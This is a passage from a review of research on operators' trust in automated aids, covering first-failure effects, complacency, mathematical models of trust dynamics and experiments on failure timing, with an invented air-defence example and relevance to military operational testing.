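# Trust in automated aids over long use: first failures, complacency and how military testing can measure them

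## What trust, reliance and complacency mean for someone using an automated aid

An automated aid detects, classifies, recommends or acts for an operator, the person who uses or supervises it and remains responsible for the result. Examples include autopilots, collision warnings and radar classifiers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked since the 1970s how much operators trust such aids and whether that trust is justified. Trust can fall sharply when an operator notices an early error, and then recover slowly. After a long run without visible errors, operators check the aid less and may miss an error when one occurs.

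In an invented example, a crew member in an air-defence unit uses an aid that labels each radar track as friendly, civil or hostile and sounds an alert for the hostile ones. On her first day she compares every label with the track's speed, height and transponder reply (the identifying signal an aircraft sends back to a radar). On the fourth day the aid labels an airliner hostile. She catches the mistake because she is still checking everything, and for several weeks afterwards she treats every alert as probably wrong, including the correct ones. She notices no further mistakes, and by the third month her confidence has come back and she spends the time she used to spend on checks on the radio, the log and a second screen. On the hundredth day the aid labels a hostile aircraft as civil, and she misses the mistake because she does not look at the height and speed on her screen, which do not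 fit an airliner.

The aid may have mislabelled the same small share of tracks throughout those hundred days, even though her trust and her checking habits changed a great deal.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. For the crew member, trust is the belief that she can depend on a label when she cannot be sure what the aircraft is and a wrong answer could kill someone. Reliance is the act of accepting the label or leaving it unchecked.

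Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to act, or even as the act itself. Lee and See separate trust from both, using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure, the effort of using the aid and the operator's confidence in her own skill can also affect whether she relies on it. Anyone who treats reliance as trust will mistake the effects of these factors for a change in trust.

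Trust and reliance do not always go together in practice. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. An operator may also rely on an aid without trusting it, as when a crew member with forty tracks on the screen and two minutes to deal with them accepts labels that she would much rather check. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for military test and evaluation staff, describe operators so loaded with information that they rely on a system because they can handle no more work themselves. They also cite experiments suggesting that people under stress will follow a robot into danger without trusting it or thinking it competent. An operator can also trust an aid and still check it, for example when standing orders require a second look at every hostile label before anyone fires.

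On her first day, a user has no experience of the aid, so her trust can rest only on training, the aid's reputation and what colleagues say. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the aid has done so far), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether she is using it as they intended). She builds up her own record of the aid's performance later, and it contains only what she has noticed.

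### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right. Calibration is how closely an operator's trust or reliance matches that reliability in the conditions at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the aid can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Their example of distrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

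An operator who has little trust in a poor aid is therefore well calibrated. Razin and Alexander warn military testers against treating maximum trust as the goal, since vendors already have reason to pursue it.

The phrase "in the conditions at hand" matters because an aid's overall reliability can differ greatly from its reliability on a particular task. Suppose the crew member's aid classifies airliners almost perfectly and small drones badly. If she trusts all its labels equally, her trust may match the aid's average reliability but be too low for airliners and too high for small drones. Her trust would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't differ between the parts or functions of the system. Trust has temporal specificity if it changes as the aid's reliability changes, so hers should drop when jamming starts and the labels get worse, and rise again when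 it stops. Lee and See also describe resolution, the degree to which trust separates a good aid from a mediocre one. An operator who trusts every system moderately has poor resolution, even if one of those systems deserves that level of trust.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an aid less than the task requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions agree on the main elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. But if complacency exists only when performance suffers, nobody can observe it before an error slips through, and the term describes the error without explaining it. Some researchers therefore compare how often operators check the aid with how often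 they should, though critics of the concept consider that standard hard to set.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the studies and linked complacency to how people divide their attention. It occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. The ordinary meaning of the word, smugness or laziness, fits the research badly. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the experiment that first demonstrated the effect. Participants missed the automation's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, but the effect disappeared when watching the automation was their only job. The crew member stopped checking labels as her radio and log work increased, and an observer could have thought she was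 working hard.

Trust contributes to complacency but is not the same thing. Gouraud and colleagues report that operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error and put less effort into monitoring. Merritt and colleagues point out that workload can also draw attention away from an aid the operator does not much trust. Trust and complacency can be only loosely linked. In an older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, participants first answered a questionnaire on "complacency potential", made up largely of questions about trust in machines. With an aid of constant reliability, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers only 18.7%, the opposite of what the questionnaire's name would suggest. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs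 further study.

Merritt and colleagues wrote new questions about attitudes to monitoring and put them to 475 people online. These attitudes predicted how often respondents said they would check an aid in imagined busy situations (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), even after allowing for their general readiness to trust machines. This supports treating trust and checking as separate, although what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do on watch.

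Complacency also differs from the vigilance decrement, in which a person detects fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, and which can occur without an aid. Complacency develops from experience with an aid that works, so a complacent operator can miss a wrong label five minutes into a shift.

### Two meanings of the first-failure effect

A first failure is the first error an operator encounters when using the aid, whether or not they notice it. Researchers link it to two effects. One is the loss of trust after an operator notices the failure, as in the crew member's reaction to the mislabelled airliner. The other is that the operator doesn't notice the failure at all. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what happens when an aid works correctly many times and then fails. They distinguished wrong advice, which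 the operator may follow (automation bias), from missing advice, where the operator may not see that anything needs doing (complacency).

An error can lower an operator's trust in an aid only if she learns of it. An error she misses looks to her like another correct result and, if anything, strengthens her trust. The two effects are therefore compatible, even though operators react too strongly to a single error in one and don't react at all in the other. They need opposite remedies, since a distrustful operator needs reasons to use the aid and a complacent one needs reasons to check it.

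Both effects can occur in the same person at different times. The crew member noticed the aid's first failure while she was still checking it, and she lost trust. She missed the failure on the hundredth day, which came after a long run without errors. Both effects can even follow from the same error. If the airliner had never appeared, the first failure would have come on the hundredth day. She would have missed it, but her trust could still have collapsed the next morning if her officer had played back the recording.

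High expectations can contribute to both effects. Razin and Alexander describe a bias called the perfect automation schema, in which a person expects a machine to perform almost flawlessly and is reluctant to forgive its errors. Someone with this bias sees little reason to check the machine's work and is likely to react badly to an error they find.

### Misses and false alarms

An automated warning aid can fail to alert when a target or fault is present, which is a miss, or alert when none is present, which is a false alarm. Razin and Alexander report that the American Patriot air-defence system has made both errors. In the 1991 Gulf War it failed to engage an incoming missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot units mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

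Operators learn different things from false alarms and misses, partly because they discover them so differently. An operator discovers a false alarm when she checks an alert and finds nothing there. After enough of these, she answers alerts slowly or ignores them. A miss produces no alert, so she discovers it only if she was already looking at the raw data or when the consequences arrive. She learns that she can't rely on silence, but to act on that she has to watch the raw data herself, at the expense of her other tasks.

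In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) named the two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is taking no precautions while the system is silent. Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than the usual term, which covers accepting any of the aid's output, including alerts.

A small calculation shows how unevenly experience delivers the two lessons. Imagine a poorer aid than the crew member's. Of every 1,000 tracks 10 are hostile; the aid flags 9 of those and also flags 20 of the 990 harmless ones. It is right about 979 tracks, a reliability of 97.9%. The chance that an alert is correct is

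P(hostile | alert) = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b)),

where b is the share of tracks that are hostile (0.01), h the share of hostile tracks the aid flags (0.9) and f the share of harmless tracks it flags (about 0.02). The answer is 9 in 29, or 31%. The aid's silence, meanwhile, is correct 970 times in 971. At 50 tracks a shift, an operator meets a false alarm about once a shift and a miss about once in twenty shifts. She will soon think poorly of the alerts, and rightly. She may work for months before she knowingly meets a miss.

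*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) directly compared false alarms with misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. Each did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a fault. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two had aids that were right in 60% of trials, one making only false alarms and the other only misses.

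Students with the miss-prone aid stopped trusting its silence and checked for faults themselves. When the aid missed a fault, they missed it too only 5% of the time, and they acted on every alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse. On d′, a measure of how well a person tells faults from normal readings, they scored 2.04, against 2.61 for the miss-prone group and 3.03 for students with no aid. Their steering suffered too, even in trials where the aid stayed silent and nothing was wrong. They could have trusted that silence completely, because the aid never missed a fault, but the false alarms had still made them use the aid less well.

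The result suggests that false alarms damage an operator's use of the whole aid, while misses mainly damage her use of it when it raises no alarm. However, the groups had only eight people each, and the experimenters told participants in advance which kind of error to expect, so a first failure could not surprise them. An operator who expects misses and catches 95% of them is in a very different position from one who has not seen a miss in months.

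### Where operational tests come in

Armed forces examine how operators and aids work together mainly in the operational test, in which representative users try out a military system under realistic conditions, usually before it is widely fielded. This test comes late in development, after the contractor and then the developmental testers have examined whether the equipment performs as it should. Its purpose is to find out whether the soldiers or sailors who will use the equipment can do their job with it. Razin and Alexander argue that testers cannot evaluate a system separately from its operators at this stage, that trust needs enough time and interaction to build, and that testers should reassess, once in service, any system that learns or changes. A two-week test that began on the crew member's first day would record the mislabelled airliner and her loss of trust, but would end long before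 she stopped checking.

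## How trust moves after each success and failure

The crew member's trust collapsed on the fourth day and took weeks to return. Predicting such a fall, or how long it will last, requires a rule that turns a sequence of right and wrong outputs into a level of trust. Researchers have proposed several such rules since the early 1990s. In most of them, a failure can change trust more than a success does. They differ on whether a long good record reduces the effect of a failure, and on whether trust recovers in small steps or all at once.

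### Lee and Moray's equation

In a study published in 1992 by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). The first ten trials were training, and a pump stopped responding accurately on trials 26 and 40 (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*). Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

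Lee and Moray first tried a regression in which trust depended only on the current fault and the plant's current output. That left out memory, so they fitted a time-series equation, which also uses values from the trial before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out and a term for random variation added, it reads:

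T(t) = 0.570·T(t−1) − 0.740·F(t) + 0.296·F(t−1) + 0.062·P(t) − 0.013·P(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is the trust rating after the current trial, and T(t−1) the rating after the previous one. People carry 57% of their earlier trust into the new rating.
- F(t) is the size of the current fault, from 0 for none to 4 for a pump that misses its setting by about 35%. Each step on this scale takes 0.74 points off trust at once.
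- F(t−1) is the previous trial's fault. Its positive sign gives back 40% of what that fault cost.
- P(t) and P(t−1) are the plant's performance on the current and previous trials, as a percentage of the best possible. Ten extra points of performance add 0.62 to trust at once, and about a fifth of that comes off again on the next trial.
- a(t) is random variation.

Under this equation, trust returns quickly after a brief fault. In an invented example, trust is steady at 8 when a fault of size 4 strikes for a single trial and cuts output by 20 points. The fault lowers trust by 2.96 points and the lost output lowers it by another 1.24, so trust drops to 3.8. On the next trial, with the pump working again, trust rises to about 7.05, then to 7.5 and 7.7 on the following two. If the fault persists instead, trust keeps falling for several trials before it levels out. *Trust, self-confidence, and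 operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on the pasteurisation plant, also reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. Trust recovers more slowly than the pump, which can work perfectly again at once, but much faster than it did for the crew member, who was suspicious for weeks.

Raeth and Reising, citing Moray, report that adding outcomes from two or three trials back did not improve the equation's fit. Older events still count through T(t−1), which contains a shrinking trace of everything before it. But the equation does not include the length of the good record, so the same fault lowers trust by the same number of points after two good trials as after forty. It also doesn't cap trust at 10, the top of the scale. With perfect output and no faults, trust would settle at about 11.4.

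Lee also predicted how much operators used the three automatic controllers, with a similar time-series model. It combined trust, the operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases, and accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody has explained why trust should be a simple sum of earlier trust, performance and faults, or tested whether it is. They also doubt that the equation can be used outside the juice plant, since a user must first define faults and performance for the new setting. Raeth and Reising tried to adapt it to a fighter cockpit by adding a term for danger and replacing the single previous trial with a weighted average over many earlier moments. They assumed that inexperienced pilots would give recent events much more weight than experienced pilots would.

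In a simulated three-hour mission with seven failures, trust fell to 14% of its maximum for the inexperienced pilot and 19% for the experienced one, but the inexperienced pilot's trust returned to 90% about 17 minutes sooner. Both differences follow from the assumed weights. Because the tests were computer runs without pilots, they show how strongly an assumption about memory affects the predicted recovery, not how real pilots recover.

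### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang proposed a model in 2020 in which the length of the record does matter. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, restate it. The model treats trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Good experience accumulates in a and bad experience in b. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

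trust = a / (a + b)

Each success of the aid adds a weight ws to a, and each failure adds a weight wf to b. The starting values of a and b reflect a person's earlier experience with automation in general. If ws and wf both equal 1, this is the textbook Bayesian way to estimate an unknown success rate. With unequal weights, a person learns more from one kind of outcome than the other.

Suppose a person starts with a = b = 2, so trust is 0.50. Each success adds ws = 1 to a, and each failure adds wf = 4 to b. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. After two successes, a is 4 and trust is 4/6, or 0.67. A failure then raises b to 6, and trust drops to 4/10, or 0.40. It takes eight more successes, which raise a to 12, to bring trust back to 0.67. The table compares this with a failure that comes much later.

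| Failure comes after | Trust before | Trust after | Successes needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 40 successes | 0.95 | 0.88 | 84 |

The late failure lowers trust less because one bad outcome counts for little against 40 good ones. It also takes longer to undo, because each further success counts for little too. In general, the number of successes needed to restore trust fully is (wf/ws)·(a/b), with a and b taken just before the failure, so it grows with the person's trust at that point. After the late failure, 12 successes bring trust back to 0.90, and the remaining 72 of the 84 restore only the last few hundredths. Whether recovery from a late failure counts as slow therefore depends on how complete it has to be. Experiments that vary the timing of a failure can check the prediction.

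In this model, someone who gives each failure four times the weight of a success ends up trusting an aid less than its reliability warrants, however long they use it. If the aid is right 90% of the time, their trust settles near 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.69. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.90.

### What changes the size of a step

In both models every success or failure of a given size counts the same, whatever the operator was doing at the time. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 people. Each first looked at 150 pictures. In 40 trials they then had to say which of two pictures they had seen before, read the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and answered again. They learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid, on a scale that Yang and colleagues converted to 0–100. The average change depended on all three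 steps:

| Operator's first answer | Aid's advice | Operator's final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

In comparable cases, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when a participant who had been right ended up wrong, but by only 3.7 when the participant stuck to the right answer, even though the aid had made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out. A good final outcome did not reliably increase the trust gained from good advice, since the difference between gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points could easily be chance.

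The change in trust also depended on whether the operator's own first answer was right. Trust rose more after correct advice when the operator had first been wrong (+1.9) than when they had been right (+1.2). This is a contrast effect, in which people judge something against what they have just seen, here their own attempt. Trust also fell more after wrong advice when the operator had first been right (−5.0) than when they had been wrong (−4.2), but this difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

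The outcome bias may have another explanation. Yang and colleagues could not assign people to the rows of the table, because the rows depended on what participants chose to do. Participants who gave up a right answer to follow the aid may have trusted it more on that trial than those who kept their answer, and so had more trust to lose.

The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on how much trust changed after each success or failure. It did affect final trust, which was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain this by accumulation, because a less reliable aid causes more of the large drops in trust. For the crew member, the damage from a wrong label depends partly on whether she catches it before anyone acts on it.

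### Types of trust trajectory

The average change in trust after a success or failure can hide differences between people whose trust hardly changes and people whose trust changes a lot. Chung and Yang looked for such differences among 130 participants, who steered a drifting circle with a joystick while an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each of 100 sets of drone photographs. The detector was right in only 62% to 70% of trials. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust. Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model to each person and sorted people by their average trust and by how far the model's predictions were from their ratings.

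Participants fell into three types, which earlier studies with more reliable aids had also found. The 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that moved in small, predictable steps. The 25 "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. The trust of the 14 "oscillators" jumped up and down so much that the model's typical error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.06 for everyone else. The labels are a little misleading, because the model matched the disbelievers' trust almost as well as the Bayesians'. The disbelievers differed in their starting trust and in how they weighed evidence. For them, a failure counted on average 15 times as much as a success (6.48 against 0.43).

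With the Bayesian group's average starting values, a first failure would move trust about one and a half times as far as a first success. This fits the rule that failures count for more, even though the group's average weight was lower for a failure (1.88) than for a success (2.21). The reason is that when trust is above one half, a failure has more room to push it down than a success has to push it up. Either first trial would move trust by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, because the fitted starting values are so much larger than the weight of a single trial.

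Behaviour differed by trust type. Disbelievers accepted the detector's report without checking it in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group, and their steering was worse. Although they checked more often, they did not detect threats significantly better. Chung and Yang also predicted people's types from seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and expectations of automation, with 70% accuracy. Guessing "Bayesian" for everyone in the sample would have been just as accurate, but their method correctly identified some disbelievers and oscillators.

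Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a model with one equation for when a system does better than its own recent standard and another for when it does worse. Fifty-one people supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and reported each rise or fall in their trust. About 59% fell into an "ambivalent" group whose trust fell and rose at similar rates, though poor performance still affected it more. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. The remaining 8%, about four people, showed the reverse. The familiar pattern of fast loss and slow recovery may therefore describe some operators much better than others.

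Williams and colleagues fitted the models on one session and tested them on a second after a short rest. The largest errors were mostly smaller for models built for a single person than for the model built for everybody. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups did better still, apparently because people responded differently in the second session and the personal models had fitted the first too closely. If a person's responses can change within one sitting, a single measurement is an unreliable basis for predicting their trust months later.

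### Models in which trust switches

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) models trust as either high or low, rather than as a point on a smooth scale. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the latest events. In each of 60 trials, participants chose whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by hand. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made by itself, and after each failure it displayed an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

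Mangalindan and colleagues estimated from the choices of 16 people that a success never lowered high trust and raised low trust to high 21% of the time. After a failure, the chance that high trust stayed high ranged from 67% when the robot apologised to 88% when it denied the mistake. Low trust rarely became high after a failure, at most 10% of the time, when the robot gave a long explanation. Every failure came with a message, so the effect of failure alone is unknown.

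The model's most useful addition is that it accounts for people who stop using the aid. When participants with low trust steered by hand, their trust stayed low with a probability of 1, since they saw no robot succeed. Participants with low trust sent the robot only about half the time. To regain trust, a person must send the robot (probability about 0.5), the robot must succeed (0.75), and the success must change the person's mind (0.21). The chance of recovery is therefore about 0.08 per trial, so recovery takes about 13 trials on average. It would take about five if the person always sent the robot and it never failed. Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model omit the effect of not using the aid, because in both every good trial repairs some trust whether or not the operator was relying on it.

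Mangalindan and colleagues inferred trust from what people did, which risks confusing trust with reliance. They checked their estimates against participants' ratings after each trial, and the two rose together. But the probabilities come from a small pooled sample, and the estimates of exactly 0 and 1 are unlikely to hold in a larger one.

### Weak points of the models

Averaging across people can hide how each person's trust returns. Suppose everyone in a group has low trust, and each success has a 21% chance of fully restoring a person's trust, as in the hospital model. After n successes, the share still at low trust is 0.79ⁿ, so the group's average rises smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly. An equation like Lee and Moray's, with a lag coefficient of 0.79, gives the same curve for a group in which everyone recovers gradually. A trainer would treat the two cases differently,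 but researchers can tell them apart only by measuring the same people repeatedly.

The tasks are also short. In-person participants in the picture experiment finished their 40 trials in about nine minutes, and those with the drone photographs needed about half an hour. Lee and Moray's study is the longest, at three days. Neither their equation nor the Beta model includes elapsed time, so neither predicts any change in trust after a night's sleep or a month's leave. It is also unclear what should count as one success in real work. At 50 tracks a shift, the crew member would pass 84 correct labels before the end of her second shift. If only correct alerts count, and she gets one or two a shift, reaching 84 would take about two months. The models fit her weeks of distrust only if someone chooses the unit to produce that fit.

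Muir and Moray (1996) used a simulation similar to the pasteurisation plant to argue that trust in a machine grows from faith, through dependability, to predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. That result doesn't directly challenge the 1992 equation, but it is a reason not to assume that coefficients from one such experiment hold for people in general.

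All these models also assume the operator knows about each failure. In the experiments, participants were told after every trial whether they or the aid had been right, or an administrator reported the failed delivery. An operator at work may get no such report, and the models then count any error she misses as a success. In the worked example, if she missed the failure after 40 successes, the model would add 1 to a instead of 4 to b, and trust would rise slightly from 0.95 instead of falling to 0.88.

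## What a first failure does to trust, and how long recovery takes

The Beta model only counts successes and failures, so it predicts that twenty successes and one failure bring trust to the same level in any order. If people's trust worked this way, the crew member's trust at the end of her third month would be the same whether the aid mislabelled the airliner on the fourth day or the fortieth. Several research teams have moved a failure to different points in a session, or across several sessions, to see how its timing affects trust. Their results conflict on whether an early or a late failure harms trust more.

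### A wrong diagnosis at the start or after two hours

In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A red light then came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. If they confirmed a correct diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. After a wrong repair the light stayed red, so students who had followed bad advice would find out. They also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

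The students had practised finding faults by hand for about four hours and had passed a test on another day. Reichenbach and colleagues told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis before confirming it. The students then worked in four groups of 22. Two groups used the aid for 30 minutes, during which it diagnosed five faults correctly, and two used it for two hours, during which it diagnosed 20 correctly. In all four groups the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis. For one of the 30-minute groups and one of the two-hour groups this was the second failure, because the aid had also misdiagnosed the first fault.

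In the two-hour group with no early failure, trust was fairly high after training and rose over the first three half-hour blocks. The wrong diagnosis at the end lowered it sharply, to slightly below its starting level. In the other two-hour group, trust dropped sharply after the failure at the start and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but never reached the first group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

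Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for a single wrong one. This is an estimate, because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct ones. Both groups' results roughly fit a running tally in which one wrong diagnosis cancels about 20 correct ones, regardless of which came first.

The early failure's effect on the students' trust weakened over the two hours, but its effect on their checking hardly changed. Throughout the session, students who had met a failure at the start looked up more of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis (97.4%, against 92.0% for those who had not). When the final wrong diagnosis came, 2 of the 44 students with an earlier failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed this lasting difference in behaviour.

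Some students looked at the evidence against the aid and still failed to notice its error. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped some of the readings. The other 5 had looked at everything, but 4 of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one.

The same researchers found this more often in a companion experiment on the same simulator, where 18 of 42 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had checked every reading they needed. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted its diagnosis, while those who missed the error did not. An operator can therefore look at the necessary readings, fail to notice that they contradict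 the aid, and lose no trust in it after its first failure.

### Early failures against late ones

The spacecraft experiment ended straight after the late failure, so it doesn't show how long trust would have taken to return. The same is true of a more recent experiment on timing. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people online to review 14 images with help from an AI classifier. Some played a military operator looking for security risks, and others played a moderator protecting children on social media. For most participants, the classifier flagged one harmless image as dangerous at the start, the end or a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which of these false alarms were severe. Participants rated their trust only once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

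Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error at the end, compared with 3.35 after a mild error at the end. In the military scenario, a severe error at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error, while in the social-media scenario no comparison reached statistical significance. Freel and colleagues attribute the harm of late errors to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight than older ones, and add that a late error leaves no time for trust to recover. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because participants who saw the error on the first image then saw 13 correct answers before rating the classifier. One of them described it as having gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

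The evidence on timing is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Trust averaged 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one, across both scenarios and both levels of severity. Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference for the most direct comparison, between a severe error at the start and one at the end.

First impressions mattered more in a study that lasted several days. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and earned a small bonus if they found it. They could search by hand or ask an aid, which was either right in both searches or wrong in both. Eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions.

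When the aid was right in only one of the three sessions, people who had the good session first trusted the aid more, on average over all three, than people who had it last. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not find that people who had it second or last trusted the aid more than people whose aid was always wrong. When the aid was right in two sessions, the order of the sessions made no detectable difference. People whose aid failed in the first session and worked in the next two gained trust after each good session, so the bad start did not permanently damage their trust. These results concern an aid whose reliability changed from one session to the next, and a whole session of wrong advice is a much larger failure than one error in a good record.

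Earlier studies with robots also disagree about when a failure hurts trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which a failure at the end of a task hurt trust more than an earlier one, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite Desai and colleagues, who tracked people's trust in a robot in real time and found that early unreliability affected trust more than later unreliability.

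Some of this disagreement may come from when researchers ask about trust. In a hypothetical session of 20 trials, a failure lowers trust by 2 points, and trust then recovers by 0.2 points per trial. After a failure on trial 1, trust has fully recovered by the end, but the session average is 0.55 points lower. The same failure on trial 20 lowers final trust by the full 2 points but the session average by only 0.1. A single rating at the end would therefore make late failures look worse, while an average of repeated ratings would make early failures look worse, even though the person reacted identically to both. Desai and colleagues' real-time ratings and Freel and colleagues' single final rating fit this pattern. Neither method shows how long trust takes to recover after a late failure unless researchers continue the session afterwards.

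### Why one error can cost so much

The length of an aid's record may partly explain how much a failure lowers trust. As in the Beta model, one error weighs more in a short record than in a long one, so an early failure should lower trust more than a late one. This cannot explain why trust fell so far in the spacecraft experiment, where the one wrong diagnosis followed 20 correct ones.

That fall could be explained by the schema that Razin and Alexander describe, in which people expect machines to be perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the idea in 2003 work on a military decision aid, and Madhavan and Wiegmann took it up in a 2007 review comparing trust in people with trust in machines. If someone believes that an aid never makes mistakes, one mistake disproves the belief, however many successes came before it. A first failure should then reduce trust whenever it comes, a second should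 reduce it less because the belief has already gone, and people who know what failures to expect should lose little trust.

Trust fell less after the second wrong diagnosis, which fits this account, although by then the students also had less trust to lose. The sharp fall after the first is harder to explain, because Reichenbach and colleagues had told all the students that the aid was not perfect. A general warning may do little to change the expectation that an aid will be perfect.

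The kind of error may matter more than its timing. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson argued in 2006 that an aid loses trust when it fails on tasks that operators find easy. An operator who sees an aid get something obvious wrong may reason that it cannot be any good at the hard cases. One participant in the image experiment explained their distrust by writing that "a human would not have made that mistake". The picture experiment by Yang and colleagues offers only weak support, since the extra loss of trust among people whose own first answer had been right could be due to chance. Judging an aid by its errors on easy tasks can also mislead the operator, because tasks that are easy for a person are not always easy for a machine. An aid that misidentifies an obvious airliner may still classify distant tracks better than the operator can.

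People may also give bad news more weight than good news. In the spacecraft experiment the imbalance was far greater than the three to one that Yang and colleagues found. This would explain slow recovery, but it would not explain timing. Trust should also take many successes to return after any failure, yet in some experiments it took only one or two.

### Malfunctions that drivers soon forgave

Trust recovered much faster in two experiments in a German driving simulator. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of the car's seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car signalled a malfunction midway through the drive, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This group then drove by hand briefly before the automation took over again.

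The second experiment, with 47 people, compared drivers who knew in advance about such malfunctions with drivers who did not. The informed drivers learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced one such stop in practice. The other drivers knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

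| Drivers | Trust before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
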